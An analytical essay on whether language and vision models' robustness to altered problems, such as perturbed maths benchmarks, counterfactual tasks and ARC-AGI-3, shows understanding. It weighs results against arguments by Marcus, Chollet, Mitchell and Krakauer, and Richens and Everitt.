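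A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, particularly with so few original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under a different test that other researchers prefer, but doubt that such testing adds much. Their full table also seems to contain errors. It lists the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for two versions of Gemma 7B, although one solved 50% of the originals and the other 33%.

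Adding irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy far more, and these drops are too large for the dispute about statistical significance to affect. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question beforehand mostly did not help.

Even here, the trend across models depends on the measure. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o both lost 31.9 points, which was 76% of Mistral's original accuracy but 34% of GPT-4o's. By error ratio, GPT-4o did worse, at 7.4 compared with 1.6 for Mistral. The stronger models are easier to compare because their original accuracy was similar. Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview all solved between 92% and 96% of the original problems, and lost 62, 32 and 19 points respectively.

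Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. o1-preview subtracted the donated items, which counts as wrong on the test. But a careful pupil might have done the same, because school problems rarely mention a fact for no reason.

Later tests on GSM-Symbolic have mostly used small models. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% on it, 70.7% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 79.6% after training that focuses on how the quantities in a problem relate. The number of parameters did not change. All the models in that comparison still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

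The closest later evidence on stronger models is *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which reworded each of 130 competition-style problems in four ways. These superficial changes had little effect on the best models of 2025. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. Two Claude models each lost 3.3 points, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 6.1.

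### Problems that need a different method

A model could pass all these tests by recognizing the type of problem and applying the usual method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models check that the method still works. They had mathematically trained PhD students rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The students wrote two new versions of each problem, both worded much like the original. The original method solves the first version but not the second.

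In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they were sitting in three consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and second speakers must have been neighbours, as must the second and third. The person in the middle seat must therefore speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this problem to the original and answered 1/12, but over 20 attempts it answered correctly half the time.

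| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails | Drop, original to last | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 points | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 points | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 points | 24% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points | 18% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points | 17% |

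The error ratio shows the opposite trend, rising from 1.4 for Llama to 3.8 for o1-mini, much as it did for image classifiers. The most useful comparison is between Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-preview, because they were about equally accurate on the original problems. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy did not fall when the original method still worked, and it fell about 6 points less than Gemini's when that method failed. With only 279 problems, the 6-point difference could be due to chance.

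Much of the last drop comes from added difficulty. The annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force, which would make a problem harder for anyone. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions that no longer applied. If the 40% figure holds for all of o1-mini's failures, such errors account for roughly 9 points of accuracy. This is a real defect, but its size is very uncertain because the sample was only 20 answers.

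The results also include a clear case of memorization. MetaMath 13B, an older maths model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. On the altered versions that the old method still solves, it scored between 7% and 8% for both sets. Its score on the training-set originals had therefore overstated its ability to solve new problems.

*RIDE* (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, using harder rewrites of problems from two American competitions, the AMC and AIME. Across 23 models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% of its original value, and GPT-5's accuracy was among those that fell. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so its percentages are weak evidence about the effect of scale. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters went from three correct answers to one, a 67% drop, while the 30-billion version went from 25 to 24, a 4% drop.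 The advantage of size is more believable on the 40 AMC problems, where the small model got seven fewer right and the large one three fewer. Claude Opus 4.1 got five fewer right on the AIME set, so newer and larger models were not reliably robust.

### Changed rules and rare answers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on eleven tasks that keep a familiar procedure but change a rule. One was arithmetic in unusual bases. In base 9, for example, 14 plus 15 is 30 instead of 29, because columns carry at nine instead of ten. Others included chess with some pieces starting on different squares and a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. The researchers also checked separately whether the models understood the new rule.

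GPT-4 and the other models of that year usually did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the usual ones. They had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers but less general than the procedure. The comparison is a little harsh, because most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. But a person who can add in base 10 can find the right answer in base 9 by taking enough time, and the models often didn't find it.

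*A2RBench* (2026), a more recent test of the same kind, swaps the symbols in abstract puzzles for other symbols and measures how much accuracy falls. On the 108 original puzzles from which it generates the altered versions, GPT-5 scored higher than the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 also wrote the most text before answering. These scores don't directly measure the fall in accuracy, but they are a reason not to assume that each release of a model handles unfamiliar puzzles better than the one before.

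McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, kept a task's rule fixed and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so they expected it to favour common word sequences even when the rule alone determines the answer. One such task was decoding a simple cipher, in which each letter stands for another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words.

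The same group tested o1-preview in 2024. It did much better, with especially large gains on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Training for reasoning had greatly reduced the errors caused by the bias toward probable answers, but the model was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it needed less text to reach such answers.

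### Direct tests of model size

Comparing GPT-4 with o1 does not separate the effects of size, data and training method. Two studies from 2026 compare models from one family that differ mainly in size.

In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) left the problems unchanged but restricted how the model could word its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible token at each step. At the start of each new word, the researchers blocked the most probable token, so the model had to use the second most probable. In stronger settings, they blocked the top two, four or eight. The model then had to solve the problem without the words it would otherwise have used, somewhat like a player in the party game Taboo.

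They measured the force of each intervention in bits:

ΔS = log₂(P(preferred token) / P(forced token))

If the preferred token had a probability of 80% and the forced one 10%, the intervention measures 3 bits. The table gives the share of previously solved GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5 models still solved in the mildest setting. "Aligned" models have had further training to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

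| Parameters | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 48% |
| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

Larger models did much better, and size helped aligned models most. The smallest model gained nothing from alignment. With the top eight choices blocked, the aligned 32-billion-parameter model still solved 74% of the problems, against 13% for its base version. The test was not easier for the aligned models, because each intervention was larger for them, measured in bits.

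The fall from 93% to 85% at the largest size could easily be chance, because the researchers used only 100 problems for these comparisons. They also ran the models in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits. This hardly affected most models, but in one setting it lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62% to 44%.

The effect of alignment also differed between model families. It raised the share from 25% to 90% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters but from 14% to only 16% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama did benefit. Nearly every attempt to write computer code failed, whatever the model's size, because a program has no synonym for a word like "return". A good score on this test therefore requires both that another wording exists and that the model can find it.

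Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. Software called a tokenizer normally does this splitting before the model receives the text, and it always splits the same text the same way. For example, "time" might be a single token, but it could also be split into "t" and "ime". The researchers chose among the possible splits at random, which produced token sequences that hardly ever appeared in the models' training.

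| Qwen3 model | Maths, usual tokens | Relative drop | Question answering, usual tokens | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 44.3 | 21.1% | 47.6 | 14.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 45.9 | 19.9% | 58.1 | 12.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 45.3 | 16.2% | 65.3 | 10.8% |

The maths results are better evidence for an effect of size than the question-answering results. All three models did about equally well at maths with the usual tokens, so higher ordinary accuracy cannot explain why the drop shrinks as models grow. In question answering, the relative drop also shrinks, but this is because the larger models started higher and every model lost about 7 points. On multiple-choice tests, the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions, which made its results unusable.

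A model's size mattered less here than its family. Averaged over six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its accuracy, while Qwen3 8B lost 11%. Earlier work had found that the choice of tokens made little difference to models in English, but losses varied widely across the 27 languages in this study. They were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces, so robustness in English is a poor guide to robustness in Basque or Hungarian.

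Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English questions split into tokens in many different ways. Their best recipe raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8% when questions were split at random. Most of this gain, which they count as greater robustness, was general improvement at the task, since accuracy with the usual tokens rose by just as much and the relative drop stayed at about 8.6%.

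### Whether written reasoning carries over

Many of the newer models in these tests write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that these steps reproduce patterns from the training data and fail once a problem departs from them. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, with rules such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the string. Because they had written all the training data, they knew what was new to the models. The models did well on problems like those in training and badly on new combinations of rules, new lengths and new formats. In some of the failures, the steps looked sensible but led to a wrong answer.

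The design solves the problem of the missing reference test, but results from these models may not hold for large ones. When a small network is trained only on letter strings, nothing rewards it for learning that rules can be combined freely. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on instructions, corrections and worked examples on a vast range of subjects. In the Taboo test, too, the performance of a model with half a billion parameters collapsed almost completely while that of one with 32 billion hardly declined, so testing only the small model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the large one.

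Mathematics gives no firm answer either way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat reasoning as K steps, each of which takes in the result of the last step and the original question. If an alteration changes the question by an amount δ, they show that the final result changes by at most

(A × γᴷ + C × (1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)) × δ

Here C is how strongly a step reacts to the question, γ is how strongly it reacts to the previous step, and A is the reaction of the first step. If γ is below 1, the expression approaches C/(1 − γ) as K grows. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps dampen the effect of an alteration but can never remove it.

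The formula does not establish either claim. The upper limit it gives falls with K only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). In their set-up, the first step starts from the same blank state whether or not the question has changed, so A cannot be larger than C, and the upper limit rises with each step. As far as the formula shows, the effect itself could also reach zero even though its upper limit stays above zero.

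Their experiments are more informative. They gave four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions with differently worded instructions and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. On MATH, the variation fell from 0.48 for Llama 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3.1 and 0.10 for Qwen3. Some of this drop follows from higher accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right will give mostly the same answers however the instructions are worded. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the variation fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 to 0.37 for a version of it trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, although their accuracy was similar, at 26.6% and 28.5%. Training on long reasoning seems to have made the answers more consistent but only slightly more accurate.

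An early mistake can also make the rest of a model's reasoning go wrong. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical errors into reasoning steps that models then had to continue from. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only by 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. The large models usually recovered from the errors, which suggests that they were not merely continuing a familiar pattern.

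The mirage argument holds up better for problems that are harder than those in training. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on several kinds of easy maths problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing how to reach them. The models improved on somewhat harder problems, but the improvement levelled off as the problems grew more complex. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on the kinds of problem used in training and by 8 points on OOD problems.

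### ARC-AGI and the speed of recovery

Altered maths problems still resemble other maths problems, whereas the ARC-AGI tests are designed to remove that familiarity. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and none requires specialist knowledge. By early 2026 the best systems scored about 85% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

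In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a third version made of small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

That is a bigger drop than any altered maths problem has produced, and it supports the critics on one point, since whatever had brought systems to 85% on the grid puzzles did not carry over to working out a simple game. But the score understates what the systems could do. It depends on how efficiently a player acts compared with people, so a system that finishes a level with many wasted moves earns very little. The foundation also designs each version to be difficult for current AI, so a low score at the start partly reflects that choice, as with ImageNet-A.

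The gap then closed quickly. The foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score used the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the Standard harness is the same for every developer. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier moves that the model works from.

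The 37-point gap between the two September scores reflects the change of harness, not progress over time. It suggests that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of a long session, because a model unable to work out the rules would have failed with either harness. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing developers, but the 99.9% score is more relevant to whether a current system can handle such games at all, though OpenAI itself designed the harness features behind it.

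Someone who predicted in March that AI systems would keep failing at games like these would have been wrong within six months, but the cause of the improvement is much less clear. By September, developers had replaced the systems that failed in March with new models; the old systems had not learned to play. Once a test is public, developers can build similar games and train models on them, even if the test's own games stay secret. This training could help with the secret games, as sketches of other categories helped CLIP. That would be real generalization from one game to another, but it would depend on someone having noticed the weakness and supplied the practice.

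A fourth version could separate the two explanations if it differed from the third as much as the third differed from the second. A high score on release day would be hard to attribute to practice. If scores instead fell to near zero again and then quickly recovered, that would suggest that developers are closing gaps one at a time.

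## What a narrowing gap shows about understanding

Critics expected neural networks to stay brittle because they thought the networks did not understand anything. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system without understanding relies on surface regularities in its training data.
2. Surface regularities fail under distribution shift.
3. Growth in models and data adds regularities, not understanding.
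4. Therefore the gap between familiar and shifted data persists as systems grow.

This argument is a reconstruction, and some critics would accept more of it than others. Anyone who measures the gap by error ratio can still accept the conclusion for several of the image tests. But in percentage points the gap has narrowed on many tests, so either a premise is false or those tests did not contain the shifts their makers intended.

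### Surface regularities and why they fail

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, call brittleness a key sign that AI systems lack understanding. They say people understand through concepts, mental models of objects, situations and events that include what causes what. These models are compact, take little data to learn, and let people predict what would happen if something changed. They compare this to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Newton's short account based on gravity.

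A network can score well without understanding. In one test, a model reads an argument and picks the statement that is consistent with it. The argument might be that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the right to vote for life, and the choice is between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human accuracy. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct answer, and altered the test so that they no longer did. BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance.

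The example shows a surface cue both working and failing, but it does not show that a system without understanding must rely on such cues. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it adds odd numbers as well as even ones. One can fairly reply that the calculator's designers understood addition and built it in, whereas a network has to learn its rule from examples, but this reply limits the premise to systems that learn nearly everything from data.

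Even those systems can learn more than surface regularities. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a network that other researchers had trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. The training data were only lists of moves, but the network had learned something about the board those moves were played on, whether or not that counts as understanding Othello.

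Some regularities hold under a shift. Grass helps a model find cows in any country where cows stand in pastures. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if an enormous system of them did everything that human understanding does. Marcus answers that such a system would not match human understanding. He argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that unusual cases often require a system to generalize beyond the space of its training examples, and that this is an inherent problem for neural networks because of how they learn.

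Recent evidence supports him. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Models trained to reason did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their scores still fluctuated strongly between versions. Harder standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness. A solver that understood the structure should do equally well on every version, so some of what these models rely on does break under small changes.

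### What growth adds

Most of the disagreement is about the premise about growth. In a GPT-3-era exchange quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had changed. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he explained that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". His old networks, which copied even numbers and failed on odd ones, had approximated copying over the range they were trained on.

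This defence is weak because any gain in accuracy can count as a better approximation. If no score could count against the premise, low scores can't support it either. Evidence about which rule a model uses is more helpful. RoBERTa Large relied on word overlap far less than RoBERTa Base after the same number of passes through the same task examples, so size and pretraining can change the rule a model learns. A critic may answer that the new rule is only a better regularity, and behavioural data alone won't settle that.

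Marcus has since made a different argument, that growth is not what improved the systems. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports a November 2026 interview in which he says that companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and that nobody wants to admit it. The column gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code the company accidentally published. A university study estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

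If he is right, the forecast about growth has not failed, because nobody has tested it. But a part's share of the lines of code is a bad measure of what it contributes. As the same column points out, the surrounding program handles permissions, tools and memory without containing any knowledge of the subject. In the old expert systems, programmers wrote a specialist's knowledge into the program as rules.

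GPT-6 Astra is an awkward case for both sides. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes the model wrote while working out unfamiliar games. The model invented a shorthand for where objects were and which moves to make, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The result supports his view that symbols are useful, but it gives less support to the view that programmers have to supply them, since the model wrote these itself. Marcus also notes that outsiders know too little about how the system works to say whether size, training methods or something else produced the ability. For him, "THE key question" is how robust it is.

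François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, also separates growth from other changes. The abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Yet a year earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he had credited OpenAI's o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. The two views are consistent if bigger pretraining runs do not bring generalization but later methods can. The premise then holds, but it implies very little about the systems of 2026, which differ from those of 2020 in much more than size.

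### Three explanations of a failed forecast

A failed forecast shows that some part of the reasoning behind it was wrong, but not which part. People have drawn three quite different conclusions from the same improvement.

Some researchers conclude that the systems understand to some degree. Mitchell and Krakauer quote one who wrote that Google's LaMDA and similar models "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that people base such judgements on how good the text seems, and have attributed understanding to chatbots on very little evidence since the 1960s. Robustness is better evidence than fluency because a model cannot achieve it merely by sounding right, but the shift must be new to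 the model.

Others conclude that robustness does not require understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer leave this open. They suggest that correlations on a large enough scale might serve the same purpose as concepts, and that systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold a much firmer view. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a way to test whether a system understands a subject, describes them as completely dismissive of the idea that language models understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer describe this side of the debate as arguing that training on text teaches the form of language without its meaning, so a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one.

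Accuracy under shift has no bearing on the objection that a model does not understand because it has no body. Someone who holds that view should keep it even if the gap closes completely, and should not have cited brittleness as the reason in the first place. The evidence bears more on Mitchell's position, because she treated brittleness as a sign that a model lacks understanding. She could still doubt that some robust systems understand, since a system might lack understanding without being brittle, just as a person can have an infection without a fever.

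The tests may also have lacked real shifts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew this conclusion about CLIP and drawings, and Marcus has made a similar argument about language models. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) repeats his claim, which he dates to 1998, that neural networks generalize within their training distribution. The claim is plausible for many tests, but it needs independent evidence about the training data. Without that evidence, a critic can say that any test a model passes was inside the distribution, which makes the claim true by definition.

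Mitchell and Krakauer raise a related worry. Very large models can learn correlations too subtle for people to notice, so any test might contain some that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. If so, no score alone can show whether a model understands, and researchers have to examine how it reaches its answers, as they did with the Othello network.

### How much one result should change one's mind

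Even where the training data are known, some gains say much more than others. Suppose somebody is undecided whether a model's improvement on sketches comes from coverage or from general learning about objects. The evidence favours general learning to the extent that

ratio = P(result, if general learning) / P(result, if coverage)

exceeds 1. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the last column gives the new probability of general learning for a person who started at 50%.

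| Result | If coverage | If general learning | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, sketches in the training data | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Gain, sketches removed from the training data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 78% |
| No gain, sketches removed from the training data | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 27% |

A gain when the training data includes sketches barely helps distinguish the two explanations, because both predict it. Ten such gains would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 if they were independent, which is less than the ratio from a single gain after sketches are removed. But they would not be independent, since one broad training set could account for all ten.

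Real results don't fit the table neatly. CLIP models trained without drawings did much worse on drawings than CLIP models usually do, but still far better than chance, so the result shows neither a clear gain nor a clear lack of one. Training data for commercial models are private, so outsiders can seldom do better than the first row of the table.

The games of ARC-AGI-3 probably fall somewhere in between, because developers could practise on similar ones. In a February 2026 post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet wrote that scores would "go up fast" if big laboratories targeted the test directly. That spring, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both can be true, but they change the ratio in opposite directions. Someone who expected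 practice alone to raise scores quickly should learn little from a rise until they know how much practice there was.

### Skill and the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet had given a general reason for asking how much practice a system has had. He argued that high skill at a task does not show that a system can generalize, because its makers can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge (priors) or enough training (experience). He treated skill as only the output of learning, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

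Suppose two systems have the same ordinary score and both score 80% on sketches, but one learned from photographs and ten sketches, and the other from photographs and ten million sketches. They have the same robustness gap and the same effective robustness, though only the first has generalized much about sketches. On Chollet's account, the gap could therefore narrow as training data grow without any improvement in generalization.

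The ARC Prize Foundation tries to control for experience by counting actions, since a player who needs fewer has learned the rules from less experience with the game. With the harness that used OpenAI's own context features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games.

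This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn an unfamiliar set of rules from little experience. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet responded by saying progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and bringing forward his forecast for AGI. But the count starts when the game begins, so it leaves out whatever Astra practised in training, which is the experience that most needs controlling for under Chollet's 2019 definition. People also bring a lifetime of experience, though probably little of it with puzzles like these.

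Priors can also enter through the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had supplied the understanding of that one game, much as the calculator's designers supplied the understanding of addition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. This doubt applies even more strongly to understanding. A surgeon who took fifteen years to learn an operation may understand it better than a colleague who took five. So although Chollet's measure is a good guide to whether a model has generalized, it doesn't reliably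 show whether the model understands what it has already learned.

### When robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind use mathematics to study what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts.

The main example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what it does. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects each disease, what side effects it has, and how these change the symptoms.

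Let U be the payoff from a decision, π the agent's policy (its rule for deciding) and π* the best possible policy. Regret is the average payoff that the agent gives up by falling short of π*. The agent must keep its regret to at most δ under every shift σ in a large set:

E[U, using π under σ] ≥ E[U, using π* under σ] − δ

Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows such an agent's decisions under all these shifts, and its payoffs, can work out an approximate causal model. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff and specifies which affect which, and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can keep its regret low.

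The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Here is an invented example. An agent decides whether to flag patients for extra monitoring, without seeing any symptoms. Flagging gains 4 units if a patient has a disease and loses 1 if not. A fraction q of people exposed to a chemical have the disease. Now tell the agent that each patient has been exposed with probability p, and has otherwise been cured. The expected gain from flagging is

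p × (4q − (1 − q)) − (1 − p) = 5pq − 1

so the best policy is to start flagging when p passes 1/(5q). If the agent starts at p = 0.5, then q must be 0.4. Repeat the exercise with patients kept away from the chemical. If the agent now starts at p = 0.8, the rate of disease without exposure is 0.25. An observer who has seen only the agent's decisions has learned that the chemical raises the risk, and by how much.

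The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to do well after any local change to any relevant variable, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, such as adding 3 to it or setting it to zero. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the decision must not affect the environment. Classifying a picture meets this last condition, but making a move in a game does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases. They also exclude a few environments in which a cause happens to leave the average payoff unchanged.

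Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred does not weaken the argument. Coping with an unannounced shift is at least as hard, so it requires any knowledge that coping with a known shift requires.

No robustness benchmark comes close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, whereas the theorem concerns every local change to every variable. A model can also do well on average while handling one shift badly, and CLIP makes far too many errors on sketches to have low regret. Some of the tests involve the wrong kind of shift. Richens and Everitt say their interventions do not naturally represent selection bias, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures selected because a model failed on them.

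The theorem still implies that robustness without causal knowledge has a limit, so the reply that robustness needs no understanding works only for modest robustness, or if "understanding" means more than a causal model. The theorem supports the critics less on growth. Examples from one source, however many, may show how two variables go together without showing which causes the other. Examples from a second source can in principle settle it, even without labels. That fits the image results, where more of the same data moved models along the line and broader data lifted some of them off it, though coverage could produce the same pattern.

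Would a system that met all the conditions understand the situation? Richens and Everitt write that there is no robust control without "understanding", a word they put in quotation marks and define as having learned a causal model. This is close to the causal core of what Mitchell and Krakauer call a concept. However, the proof shows only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. A table that listed a good decision for each of a very fine grid of shifts would contain nearly that information too, and few people would say that the table understood medicine. The table would become impossibly large as the number of variables grew, so a real agent would need something more compact, but the theorem does not establish how compact it must be or what form it must take.

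A commenter on Marcus's newsletter, Marcus on AI, raises a more philosophical objection. The commenter argues that understanding with a model of the world requires grasping that it is a model and that it could turn out to be wrong about the world, a view the commenter associates with the philosophers Brian Cantwell Smith and John Haugeland. By that standard, neither low regret nor a map of the board inside an Othello network would be enough. The standard is coherent, but so far removed from accuracy that the brittleness debate is irrelevant to it.

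### What the remaining failures show

Whether the gap closes or stays open does not settle whether a model understands. According to *Understanding Understanding*, Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis have carefully collected mistakes that they take to indicate a lack of understanding in language models. Some of these mistakes are very odd, but concluding from them that a model understands nothing assumes that understanding is a single thing that a system has everywhere or nowhere.

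Competence in current models is extremely uneven. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post from July 2026, contrasts the refutation of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on games that most people can work out. Newer releases still show this unevenness. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from November 2026, describes a model that solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what its user wanted. Neither failure suggests that the mathematics was faked, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever else the model gets wrong, and a mathematician who is bad at reading people can still understand algebra.

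*Understanding Understanding* assesses understanding by the answers and explanations a system gives to a chosen set of questions, so the verdict depends on which questions are chosen. A system can therefore understand arithmetic but not kitchens. Richens and Everitt's result is also local, because it concerns only the variables that affect one payoff. They expect an agent that is robust to a smaller set of shifts to have learned part of the causal model.

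Failures count decisively against claims of generality. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not prove AGI, but that leaving it unsolved rules AGI out. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so one missing skill is enough to refute a claim of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that after Astra's results, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation itself says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

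We can't draw a similar conclusion about a single domain until we know why the system failed. Many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness were probably due to memory, and some wrong answers to altered maths problems come from ambiguous questions. The strongest evidence against understanding comes from the failures Nezhurina et al. collected, where a model solves a simple problem and then fails on a version with the same structure and difficulty. Both versions are inside the domain, and anyone who understood the first should be able to answer the second.
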